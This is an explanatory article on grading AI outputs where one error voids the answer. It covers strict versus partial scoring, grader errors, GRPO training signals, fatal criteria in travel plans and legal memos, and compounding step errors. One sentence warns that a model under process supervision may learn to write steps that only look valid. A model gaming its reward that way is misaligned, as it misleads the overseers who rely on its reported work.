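# Grading outputs where a single error invalidates the whole answer

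## What all-or-nothing grading is

All-or-nothing grading gives an answer full marks if every required part of it is correct, and no marks otherwise. It fits work in which one wrong part can spoil the rest, such as computer programs, mathematical proofs, and some plans. AI developers use it to measure how good a model is and to produce the score it learns from during training.

A programmer writes a small program that decides whether a year is a leap year. It answers yes when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100. A tester runs it on ten years, including 1900, 1996, 2000 and 2023, and it gets nine of them right. It fails on 2000 because the programmer left out the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years.

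Take a short proof that 2 = 1. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero. Multiply both sides of a = b by a to get a² = ab. Subtract b² from both sides to get a² − b² = ab − b². Factor both sides to get (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Divide by a − b to get a + b = b. Since a equals b, 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. Five of these six steps are sound, but the fourth divides by a − b, which is zero.

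The program would work as it stands in an appointments calendar that covers only the years 2001 to 2099. It would fail in software that handles birthdays on 29 February 2000, though adding one condition would fix it. The proof is worse, because its conclusion is false and so it can't be repaired. A teacher testing whether a student can factor an expression might still reasonably give it some marks. The right grade seems to depend on whether the person asking wants to rely on the answer or to learn how much its author understood.

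### Criteria and how to combine them

An all-or-nothing output is an answer that is correct only if all its required parts are correct. A criterion is one requirement that a grader checks separately. It may be a step in a proof, a line in a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must contain), or a unit test, which runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one.

The strict pass grade is 1 if the output meets every criterion and 0 if it misses any. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria met, either by one output or by a model over many outputs. The leap-year program has a criterion pass rate of 0.9 and the proof has one of 5/6 (about 0.83), but both get a strict pass grade of 0. If each criterion counts as 1 when met and 0 when missed, the strict pass grade is the product of these numbers and the criterion pass rate is their average. One missed criterion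 therefore makes the strict pass grade 0, but hardly lowers the criterion pass rate when there are many criteria.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model writes ten programs that each fail one test out of ten, and another writes nine perfect programs and one that fails all ten tests. Both have a criterion pass rate of 90%, but the first has a strict pass rate of 0% and the second has one of 90%. Anybody who needs programs that work should prefer the second.

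These measures follow two general rules. Additive scoring adds up points for criteria, so success on one can make up for failure on another. It produces partial credit, meaning any score between zero and full marks for an output that is not fully correct. Conjunctive scoring gives credit only when an output meets every criterion in a group. A strict pass is conjunctive scoring with all criteria in one group.

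Specialists in educational testing have long distinguished these rules, and they call the additive kind compensatory. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, imagine a test with a pass mark of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student gets 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra. The total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks, so the student passes under a compensatory rule but fails under a conjunctive one, which requires a pass in each subject. They think compensation makes no sense for some subjects, because reading English very well does not make up for being unable to speak it. They favour it for many academic subjects, partly because a longer set of questions usually gives a steadier score than a shorter one, and under a conjunctive rule the least reliable of the separate scores can decide the result. The choice was still under discussion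 in 2006, when Rogers and Ricker, in *Epilogue*, closed a set of articles on pass marks by asking for more research on it. They tied the choice to whether a test measures one ability or several.

The school analogy is limited because a student who is weak in geometry can still use algebra, whereas the sound steps of the proof that 2 = 1 do nothing to establish its conclusion.

Practical schemes often mix the rules. In the geometry and algebra example, points add up within each subject before the conjunctive rule applies between them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three options for grading AI systems that carry out tasks: a weighted total that must reach a threshold, a binary rule under which every check must pass, or a hybrid. Its example of a strict rule is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs reported faults in real Python software. A repair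 counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. Under a hybrid rule, a fix to a login system might get no credit unless it rejects empty passwords, and then earn points for tidy code.

### Graders and their mistakes

The grader is whatever assigns the score. For programs, it is usually a test suite, a set of unit tests that a computer runs automatically. For proofs in a formal language such as Lean, it can be a proof checker, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of the language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) classes both as symbolic verifiers. Such graders take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they can fail to recognize a valid answer in a form their designer did not foresee.

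A human expert copes better with unexpected answers and can judge qualities that no existing test covers. But experts are too slow and expensive to grade most of the millions of answers that a training run may produce. A common substitute is a general-purpose language model prompted with the answer and grading instructions, often a rubric. It handles free-form text well, but its grade for the same answer may change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises checking such graders against human judgement.

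A trained reward model is a neural network that has learned to score from labelled examples. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one standard design, in which the network reads a problem and a partial solution and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes that number towards 1 when the label is "correct" and towards 0 when it is "incorrect". In other designs, the model first writes a critique, and the score comes from the probability it then assigns to "yes" as against "no". A 0.9 from a reward model is closer to a degree of confidence that the work is right, whereas the leap-year program's 0.9 is the share of tests it passed. Getting a strict pass or fail from a reward model therefore requires choosing a threshold.

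All of these graders make mistakes, either passing a wrong output (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject). If the tester had left the year 2000 out of the ten test years, the leap-year program would have earned a strict pass despite being wrong. Strict grading doesn't catch errors that no criterion covers. Grading only the final answer can also lead to false accepts. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. If the task was to show a valid method, giving full marks is a false accept.

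Anthropic gives an example of a false reject from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, a good script saved elsewhere fails.

Raising a pass mark means that fewer people who deserve to fail will pass, but more who deserve to pass will fail. Which mistake matters more depends on the use. Zieky and Perie observe that on a test for airline pilots, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly the more harmful mistake. In most school settings, they regard the choice as a question of values that data can't settle. They add that if passing the undeserving did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone. A strict pass already puts the mark at the top of the scale, so to reduce false accepts further, the designer has to write better criteria or more of them.

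### How a grade becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so training raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

A score alone does not determine whether training should make an answer more or less likely. Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why* that a score of 0.7 could be a good result on a very hard question or a poor one on an easy question. The training procedure therefore needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the model's likely score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which requires fewer computing resources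 because it takes the baseline from the model's other answers to the same question.

The procedure runs as follows. The model writes several answers to one problem, say eight. The grader scores each of them. The procedure then computes an "advantage" for every answer:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The update makes tokens more likely if their answer has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A cap limits how much a single update can raise any token's probability, so that one lucky batch does not change the model too much. In Verma's example, four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the two right answers become more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. GRPO with scores of 0 and 1 is still in use, and *Structure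 Over Scale* (2026) builds on it.

Here is the arithmetic for some groups of eight.

| Scores of the eight answers | Average | Advantage of the best answers | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| two score 1, six score 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| one scores 1, seven score 0 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| one scores 0.1, seven score 0 | 0.0125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| all score 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all score 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

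Only the comparison within the group matters. An answer that earns a tenth of the marks among seven total failures is reinforced as strongly as a perfect answer would be in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Training can also discourage an answer that earned partial credit. Bista gives an example of four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.625. The half-right answer has a normalized score of about −0.30, so training makes it less likely. If the other three answers had scored 0, training would have made it more likely.

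When all eight answers score 0, the average is 0 and each answer differs from it by 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The usual convention, stated in *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), is to set every advantage to 0. Some versions add a tiny number to the divisor, which gives the same result. The scores then don't make any token more or less likely, and *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward-driven part of the update is zero. Some versions of GRPO also penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, often its starting point. That penalty can still contribute to the update, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

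*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization (2026)* stresses that the grader's verdicts are valid here, even though the method gets no signal from them. If eight leap-year programs all fail on the year 2000 and nowhere else, strict grading gives them all 0, and the model doesn't learn that they were one condition away from correct. A pass-rate reward, which equals the fraction of tests a program passes, would give them all 0.9, and the model would still learn nothing. This reward produces a signal only when programs in the same group pass different numbers of tests.

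A group of eight answers provides no training signal when all its scores agree, and how often that happens depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If each answer independently earns a strict pass with probability p, the chance that all eight scores agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the formula for groups of any size. The chance is below 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 43% for one it solves one time in ten, and 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model almost always solves is equally uninformative, though there is less left to learn from it. A strict grader therefore tends to provide no signal on the hardest problems, where a developer might most want the model to improve.

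One remedy is to train only on problems with mixed results. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps every update informative, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems.

In all these examples the model receives outcome supervision, which is feedback on only the finished result, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a false one. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps, so it could mark down the division by zero in the proof that 2 = 1 while approving the factoring before it. Bista warns, however, that step labels are expensive and that a model may learn to write steps that only look valid.

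## Deciding which errors should fail a plan or a professional document

Strict grading depends on a well-chosen list of criteria. Graders will reject useful work over trivial requirements on the list, and they will accept dangerous work if the list leaves out vital ones. As with the leap-year program, whether an error is fatal depends on what the output is for.

To sort the criteria, a designer can take them one at a time, imagine an output that fails this criterion and meets all the others, and answer three questions:

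1. Can the user still use the output for its purpose?
2. If not, would the user notice the defect before acting on the output?
3. What would the repair cost at the point where the user notices?

A criterion is fatal if failing it makes the output unusable, unless the user is sure to notice the defect in time and can repair it with much less work than starting again. All other criteria are non-fatal and belong in a score that allows partial credit.

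In *KWBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Maloo (2026) argues that a thorough answer that misses the central point is riskier than an obviously incomplete one, because it gives the reader false confidence. Maloo also suggests working backwards from mistakes, so that each fatal criterion corresponds to a specific error with a concrete consequence. People who disagree about the ideal answer can often still agree that the error would do harm.

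In a plan for a trip to an island near Naples, the flight lands at 16:40, the taxi to the port takes half an hour, and the last ferry leaves at 17:00. Everything else in the plan is right. The traveller can't follow it, but may not notice, because each line looks reasonable until somebody adds up the times. The mistake takes a few minutes to fix before booking, but a traveller who discovers it at the port has to pay for a hotel room in Naples and loses a night on the island. The missed connection is therefore fatal, especially if an AI agent buys the tickets itself. If another ferry left at 18:00, the same mistake would be non-fatal because the traveller would lose only an hour.

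A planned visit to a closed museum usually spoils only an afternoon. *TravelEval* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, measures failed transport connections separately from visits that fall entirely outside opening hours. A designer could therefore fail any plan with a failed connection and count visits outside opening hours as part of a weighted score.

Some defects are so common that almost no output would pass if they were fatal. *Trip+* (2026) found pacing problems, such as overfull days or too little rest, in 99% of the travel plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that had already counted as valid. Most travellers can drop a stop when they get tired, but an exhausting schedule could be a fatal defect for someone recovering from surgery. Small defects can also add up to a plan that nobody would want, which is a reason to set a minimum score on the non-fatal criteria as well.

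### A legal memo with one missing risk

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, takes a much stricter approach. In May 2026 it released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), described in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). LAB has 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task.

Each task imitates an assignment from a law firm partner to a junior lawyer. The AI agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, only some of which matter. It has to find the relevant facts and produce a document that the partner could review. Experts wrote the rubrics, which list pass-or-fail criteria for the document's facts, conclusions, citations, severity ratings, recommendations, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting.

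One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The folder holds eight important contracts and some less relevant papers, such as an annual report. The agent must find the change-of-control provisions (clauses that take effect when a company gets a new owner) and write the deal team and the board a memo on the risks. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. Each issue has four to nine criteria, which check the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. One fairly simple criterion requires the memo to note that a licence from Pinnacle stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the total financial exposure, a single timeline for all the consents the buyer needs, and a reconciliation of contracts that define "change of control" differently.

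A task counts as complete only if the document meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by saying that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80% useful. A missing risk could change the price, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or come to light after the deal has closed.

The three questions support treating a missing risk as a fatal error when a board relies on the memo. Suppose the memo leaves out the Pinnacle licence. The board would then set a price without knowing that the target may lose an exclusive right. Nothing in the memo marks the gap, so a reader could find it only by going back to the contracts. The omission is easy to fix before closing but may be impossible to fix afterwards.

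A lawyer reads the memo before the board does, however. Grupen and colleagues expect lawyers to delegate work to agents and then review it, and a nearly complete draft can save the reviewer a lot of time. Suppose that writing the memo from scratch takes 20 hours, checking a draft against all the contracts takes 6, and adding a missing issue takes 2. A perfect draft saves the lawyer 14 hours and a draft with one missing issue saves 12, but the incomplete draft scores zero under strict grading. These invented figures hold only if the lawyer checks every contract. A lawyer who trusts a polished draft and skips the check saves more time, but any risk missing from the draft will also be missing from the memo the board reads. The strict rate is therefore useful to a firm deciding whether it can stop checking, but it is a poor estimate of how much time the drafts save a firm that will keep checking.

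Another objection is that many lines in such a rubric are not fatal. The argument about eight risks out of ten justifies failing a memo for omitting a risk, but not for a formatting choice, which the partner will see at once and can correct in a minute. A severity rating of "medium" instead of "high" falls between the two, because a careful reader can correct it if the memo sets out the facts. Harvey argues that all-pass grading matches how lawyers review high-stakes work. A partner may return a memo for bad formatting, but that doesn't mean the partner considers it worthless.

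The distinction matters because a model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most tasks. In November 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) met 96.3% of LAB's criteria but completed only 27.1% of its tasks. Without a rubric that sorts criteria by importance, these figures don't show how many of the failed documents omitted a vital risk and how many had a trivial fault. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, notes on LawNext that Harvey sells products in this market and that its team, with its research partners, chose what counts as good legal work. He doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable, but a law firm with other priorities might well sort the 57 lines differently.

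### Plans that a computer can execute

A program can find fatal errors in many plans by simulating them. In automated planning, each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which change the state of the world. A validator starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions against the current state and then applying its effects. It rejects the plan if a precondition does not hold, or if the goal does not hold after the last action.

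In the Naples example, the traveller's flight arrives at 16:40 and a taxi gets them to the port at 17:10. Boarding the ferry requires being at the port by 17:00, so the validator rejects the plan at that step. The later steps, such as checking in to the hotel, cannot happen because the traveller never reaches the island, but a grader that counted sensible-looking steps would still give credit for all of them.

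A plan can also fail because its actions are in the wrong order. Suppose a train requires a rail pass that the traveller must collect from an office in the city. A plan that collects the pass after the train ride contains the same actions as a correct plan, so a grader using a checklist of actions would give both full marks. Comparing a plan with a single model sequence can instead lead a grader to reject a good plan, such as one that visits two museums on the same street in a different order from the answer key when either order works equally well. Simulating the plan avoids both mistakes if the validator's model of the world is right. If the designer forgot to include a taxi ride, the validator will approve an impossible connection.

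TravelPlanner, a widely used benchmark from 2024, checks something simpler, using 1,225 travel requests at three levels of difficulty. According to *ATLAS-Bench* (2026), programs check each itinerary against travel records. Hard constraints, such as a budget or a type of room, come from the request. Commonsense constraints, such as a reasonable route between cities, apply even when the request doesn't mention them. ChinaTravel, a related benchmark, expresses its constraints in a small programming language that a computer can run on the plan.

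The benchmark reports separate rates for single constraints and for whole plans. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) gives the formulas:

micro pass rate = constraints met, over all plans ÷ constraints that apply, over all plans

macro pass rate = plans that meet all their constraints of one group ÷ all plans

The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both groups, so it is a strict pass rate, while the micro rate is a criterion pass rate. The table shows both rates, in per cent, for four systems on TravelPlanner. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for the first three, including its own system, SDP. The set-ups differ, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

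| System | Commonsense, micro | Commonsense, macro | Hard, macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.5 | 26.7 | 55.6 | 12.8 |
| ATLAS, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 48.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 |
| SDP, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.2 | 61.7 | 93.8 | 61.7 |
| Behavior Forest | 98.4 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 91.7 |

Reflexion met four in five commonsense constraints but produced an acceptable plan only about one time in eight. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In one test in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), refining the first draft lowered the commonsense micro rate from 88.9% to 81.1% but raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35%. A developer who tracked only the micro rate would have rejected a useful change.

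Final pass rates on TravelPlanner have risen from under 1% to over 90%. According to *TREK* (2026), the original agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, passed 0.6% of the time. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the 180 validation requests. Behavior Forest reached 91.7% when it had to look up the travel information itself and 94.4% when it was given the information in advance. These systems break the problem into parts and check constraints while they plan. Stronger models are not the main reason for the rise, since TriFlow used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the table, Reflexion and SDP use the same model, yet their final rates are 12.8% and 61.7%. SDP shows the model only options that already satisfy the constraints, so the planner does some of the grader's checking.

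Plans that fail TravelPlanner aren't necessarily useless, because it also mixes fatal and non-fatal criteria. One of its commonsense constraints is variety in restaurants. Eating at the same place twice would hardly ruin a holiday, but it fails the plan just as exceeding the budget does.

The final rate also doesn't distinguish a bad plan from no plan. An earlier system, llm-rwplanning, delivers an itinerary only when it can meet every commonsense constraint. Out of 100 requests, it produces about 85 good plans, 5 bad ones and 10 blanks. Behavior Forest produces about 92 good plans and 8 bad ones, which gives it the better final rate, but 94% of the plans that llm-rwplanning delivers are good. A traveller who would book without checking might prefer llm-rwplanning, since everybody notices a blank.

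An agent that carries out a plan, rather than only writing one, can sometimes recover from a mistake. In SDP, the agent states a condition that should hold after its next action, acts, and checks the result. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent tries another action, and after several failures it replaces the rest of the plan. How much this helps depends on the environment. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, most successful runs needed at least one new plan, and Jeong and colleagues estimate that removing replanning would cut the score from 59.2 to 27.5. In TravelPlanner, success fell steadily as the number of new plans rose, because replanning can't help when no available option fits the constraints.

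Agents can also recover from errors when drafting documents. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that agents that checked and revised their drafts did better on LAB than those that stopped at the first version. A criterion such as "the agent makes no mistake at any point" would penalise an agent for a mistake it later corrected. When an agent carries out a task, the fatal criteria should describe the final state and any irreversible action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket or sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

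### Scoring rules between the extremes

Once the designer has sorted the criteria, the scoring rule has to respect the sorting. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, offer a way to test this. Their measure, failure score retention, is the largest share of the marks that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and meeting all the others. When all weights are positive, the formula is:

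failure score retention = 1 − (weight of the lightest core criterion ÷ total weight)

If the 57 criteria for the merger memo had equal weights, an answer that failed one core criterion would still score about 98%. An answer that omitted a whole legal issue would fail four to nine criteria and still score between 84% and 93%. The pass mark would have to be above 98% to fail an answer that missed a single core criterion, and it would then also fail any answer with a single formatting error.

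Aich and colleagues calculated the measure for 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and GDPval (a collection of professional tasks). The average was 0.95. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the order of importance, the heavier weights tended to go to the less essential criteria. However, the judges were all GPT-5.5, playing five different experts, and a criterion counted as core if at least three called it essential. The result therefore shows that rubric writers often disagree with a language model about what matters, and human specialists might side with the writers. The voting method would work equally well with people, and a designer could use it to settle disputes about which criteria are fatal.

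Unequal weights are the obvious remedy for high retention. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats the plain, correct answer "Paris". The paper's method calculates weights by asking a language model which criterion in each pair is more important, with every pair presented in both orders. The criterion that wins a comparison should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. If the multiple is 3, correctness gets 60% of the weight and the heading and closing get 20% each, so the correct answer wins by 60 to 40.

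With ten equally minor criteria instead of two, correctness would have a weight of 3 against a combined 10, and the wrong answer could again outscore the correct one. More generally, additive weights can heavily penalize one error, but not each of many different errors. If a rubric has k core criteria, the lightest can carry at most 1/k of the total weight, so failure score retention can't fall below 1 − 1/k. If a memo has nine equally vital issues, each treated as one criterion, an answer that misses only one keeps at least 8/9 of the marks (89%), even if nothing else in the rubric carries any weight.

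A veto can. It is a rule that sets the score to zero, or caps it at a low value, if the output fails a particular criterion, whatever else the output achieves. KWBench applies vetoes to a whole group of criteria. Each of its 223 tasks has a rubric with three tiers of five criteria: mandatory, good-to-have and ideal. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. For all other answers:

score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

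An answer that meets all five mandatory criteria, three good-to-have criteria and one ideal criterion scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.66, but an answer that fails one mandatory criterion scores 0 even if it meets the other fourteen criteria.

One KWBench task is to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. Three colleagues have resigned because of his behaviour, he has sued a former employer, and he alone maintains three critical systems. Maloo derived the mandatory criteria by asking how the engineer could use each part of a conventional plan in court. For instance, if the plan tells him to take part in code reviews, he can say his colleagues refused to cooperate. One such goal can compromise the whole document, because his lawyer needs only one flaw to exploit. Every leading model Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero. Across the benchmark, answers that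 scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria, so additive scoring would have given substantial marks to polished work on the wrong problem.

The weak point of KWBench's design is that every task has the same number of mandatory criteria, although the number of fatal errors surely varies between tasks. A fixed number may lead designers to make minor criteria mandatory or vital ones optional. KWBench also reserves one mandatory criterion in each task for basic facts from the documents. A wrong figure there sets the whole score to zero, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

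To see how the rules differ, suppose that 45 of the merger memo's 57 criteria are fatal and the other 12 concern formatting. One memo omits a legal issue and so fails six fatal criteria, while another covers every issue but fails six formatting criteria.

| Scoring rule | Memo that omits a legal issue | Memo with six formatting faults |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 89% | 89% |
| Fatal criteria weigh three times as much | 88% | 96% |
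| Strict pass on all 57 criteria | 0% | 0% |
| Veto for fatal criteria, then 40% plus up to 60% for formatting | 0% | 70% |

Only the veto separates the two memos clearly. But it also gives a memo that covers eight of nine issues the same score as a blank page, which a reviewer who plans to check the contracts would find absurd. Capping the score of failed memos at, say, 30% and ranking them below that cap would still distinguish such a memo from a blank page.

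Another option is to publish a strict pass rate and a weighted score side by side. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 123 financial research tasks, each worth 100 points. One task is to calculate Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all American social media advertising revenue. The rubric gives 20 points for finding the right sources, 50 for extracting the figures, 10 for adding up Meta's four quarters, 10 for the division and 10 for reporting the answer, 72.45%. An agent that makes its first mistake in the division loses only the last 20 points, so it scores 80% with a wrong answer.

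In Wang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 has the highest weighted score, 87.6% against 85.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher strict pass rate, 71.5% against 69.1%. This split seems to come from missing outputs rather than from Claude making more small mistakes and GPT fewer but larger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no valid output for six tasks and Claude for one, and the researchers scored these as zero. Among the tasks with valid outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol averages about 90% and Claude about 88%, so GPT leads on both measures.

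Two models with complete results give better evidence that the measures can disagree. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a slightly higher weighted score than DeepSeek V4 Pro, 76.8% against 75.4%, but completes 55 tasks to DeepSeek's 63. Part of the reason is that about 35% of Gemini's correct answers lacked some of the required evidence, compared with 18% of DeepSeek's. An analyst who has to defend a figure to a client would consider missing evidence fatal, but someone who wants a rough estimate would not.

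*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) ranks models by strict pass rate on 70 questions about spreadsheets but also records a verdict on each of the 791 criteria. In more than half of the tasks, the rubric has both a completeness criterion, which requires every item in a set, and an exclusivity criterion, which forbids any others. One task was to find all the codes in a medical data file that identify housebound patients. The model gave three of the eight codes and no wrong ones. A researcher who used this answer would miss patients without knowing it, so the answer fails under both the procedure for fatal errors and strict grading.

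The separate verdicts help a developer see whether a model leaves items out, adds wrong ones or gets details wrong. Adding up the verdicts would be misleading, because many criteria only forbid a particular mistake or apply only if the answer mentions a certain item. A blank answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, about a third, but it would fail every task under strict grading because each rubric has at least one criterion requiring the answer to state something.

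## Predicting how step errors add up

A gap like the one between meeting 96.3% of criteria and passing 27.1% of tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark is normal, because a model can miss any one of many requirements. If errors were independent, simple arithmetic would predict the size of the gap. Real results often differ from that prediction, and the difference is a clue to how the model fails.

### Independent steps

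Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and success on one step has no bearing on success on another. The model gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all n of them with probability:

strict pass rate = pⁿ

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes about 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

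n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when p = 0.99, and about 693 when p = 0.999. When p is near 1, the number of steps is close to 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task a model can manage ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue on this basis that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. They measured the effect with a task that requires no planning. The prompt pairs common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and the model has to look up a series of words and add their numbers.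 GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% success, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If step accuracy was constant, these results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy makes a fivefold difference in length.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for the derivation, and their own experiments contradict the first one. In a version with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

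The same model works with time instead of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a lower ratio, between a sixth and a quarter. As tasks get longer, success therefore falls faster at first than Ord's model predicts,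 and more slowly later.

### Failures that cluster

If a model fails each of two steps 10% of the time and the failures are independent, it gets both steps right 81% of the time. If the failures always occur in the same attempts, it gets both right 90% of the time. If they never occur in the same attempt, it gets both right 80% of the time. As long as the error rate of each step stays the same, a model does better under strict grading when its errors cluster in the same attempts.

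Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a human from under five minutes to more than two hours, and reported that success fell faster than pⁿ predicts as tasks got longer. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a pass rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but observed 22.2%. They attribute such shortfalls to positively correlated errors, since an agent that has made a mistake tends to persist in it.

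Persistence alone can't produce this result. The first uncorrected error fails the task, so under strict grading, further errors in the same attempt don't change the grade. They do raise the average error rate per step, so a prediction based on that average comes out too low, not too high. Something else must have reduced success, such as harder steps in the longer tasks. The multiplier of four may also be wrong. The short tasks take people up to 5 minutes and the long ones 30 to 120, a ratio of at least six, which would predict a success rate of at most 0.758⁶, or 19%. But Khanal and colleagues find that human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, so neither multiplier is reliable.

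The scores for partly finished work show how strongly failures cluster. Each task has three to six weighted subtasks. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 earned 87% of the subtask marks on average and completed 82% of the tasks. If each subtask had an independent 87% chance of success, it would have completed only 43% to 66% of them. Some of this clustering comes from how the tasks are divided. One task has separate marks for finding the cause of a slow database query, fixing it, and passing the test suite, and an agent that misses the cause will probably lose all three.

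Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its four-step tasks, and 60% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 80%, which predicts a strict pass rate of 0.8⁴, or 41%, but its actual rate is 56%. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, therefore advise multiplying the step rates within each task before averaging over tasks. They treat the product as a null model, a baseline that assumes nothing unusual is happening. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time but completes all four only 10% of the time, the number of steps explains the fall from 80% to 41%, and something else has to explain the fall from 41% to 10%.

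Repeated runs help separate hard tasks from bad luck. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

The same reasoning applies to METR's curves. By 2026 Ord had dropped the constant half-life and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve can also arise when each task has a constant failure rate but the rate differs between tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish these explanations, but running the agent twice on each task can. Suppose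 an agent passes half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, it passes 25% of them on both runs. If it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, it passes 50% on both runs.

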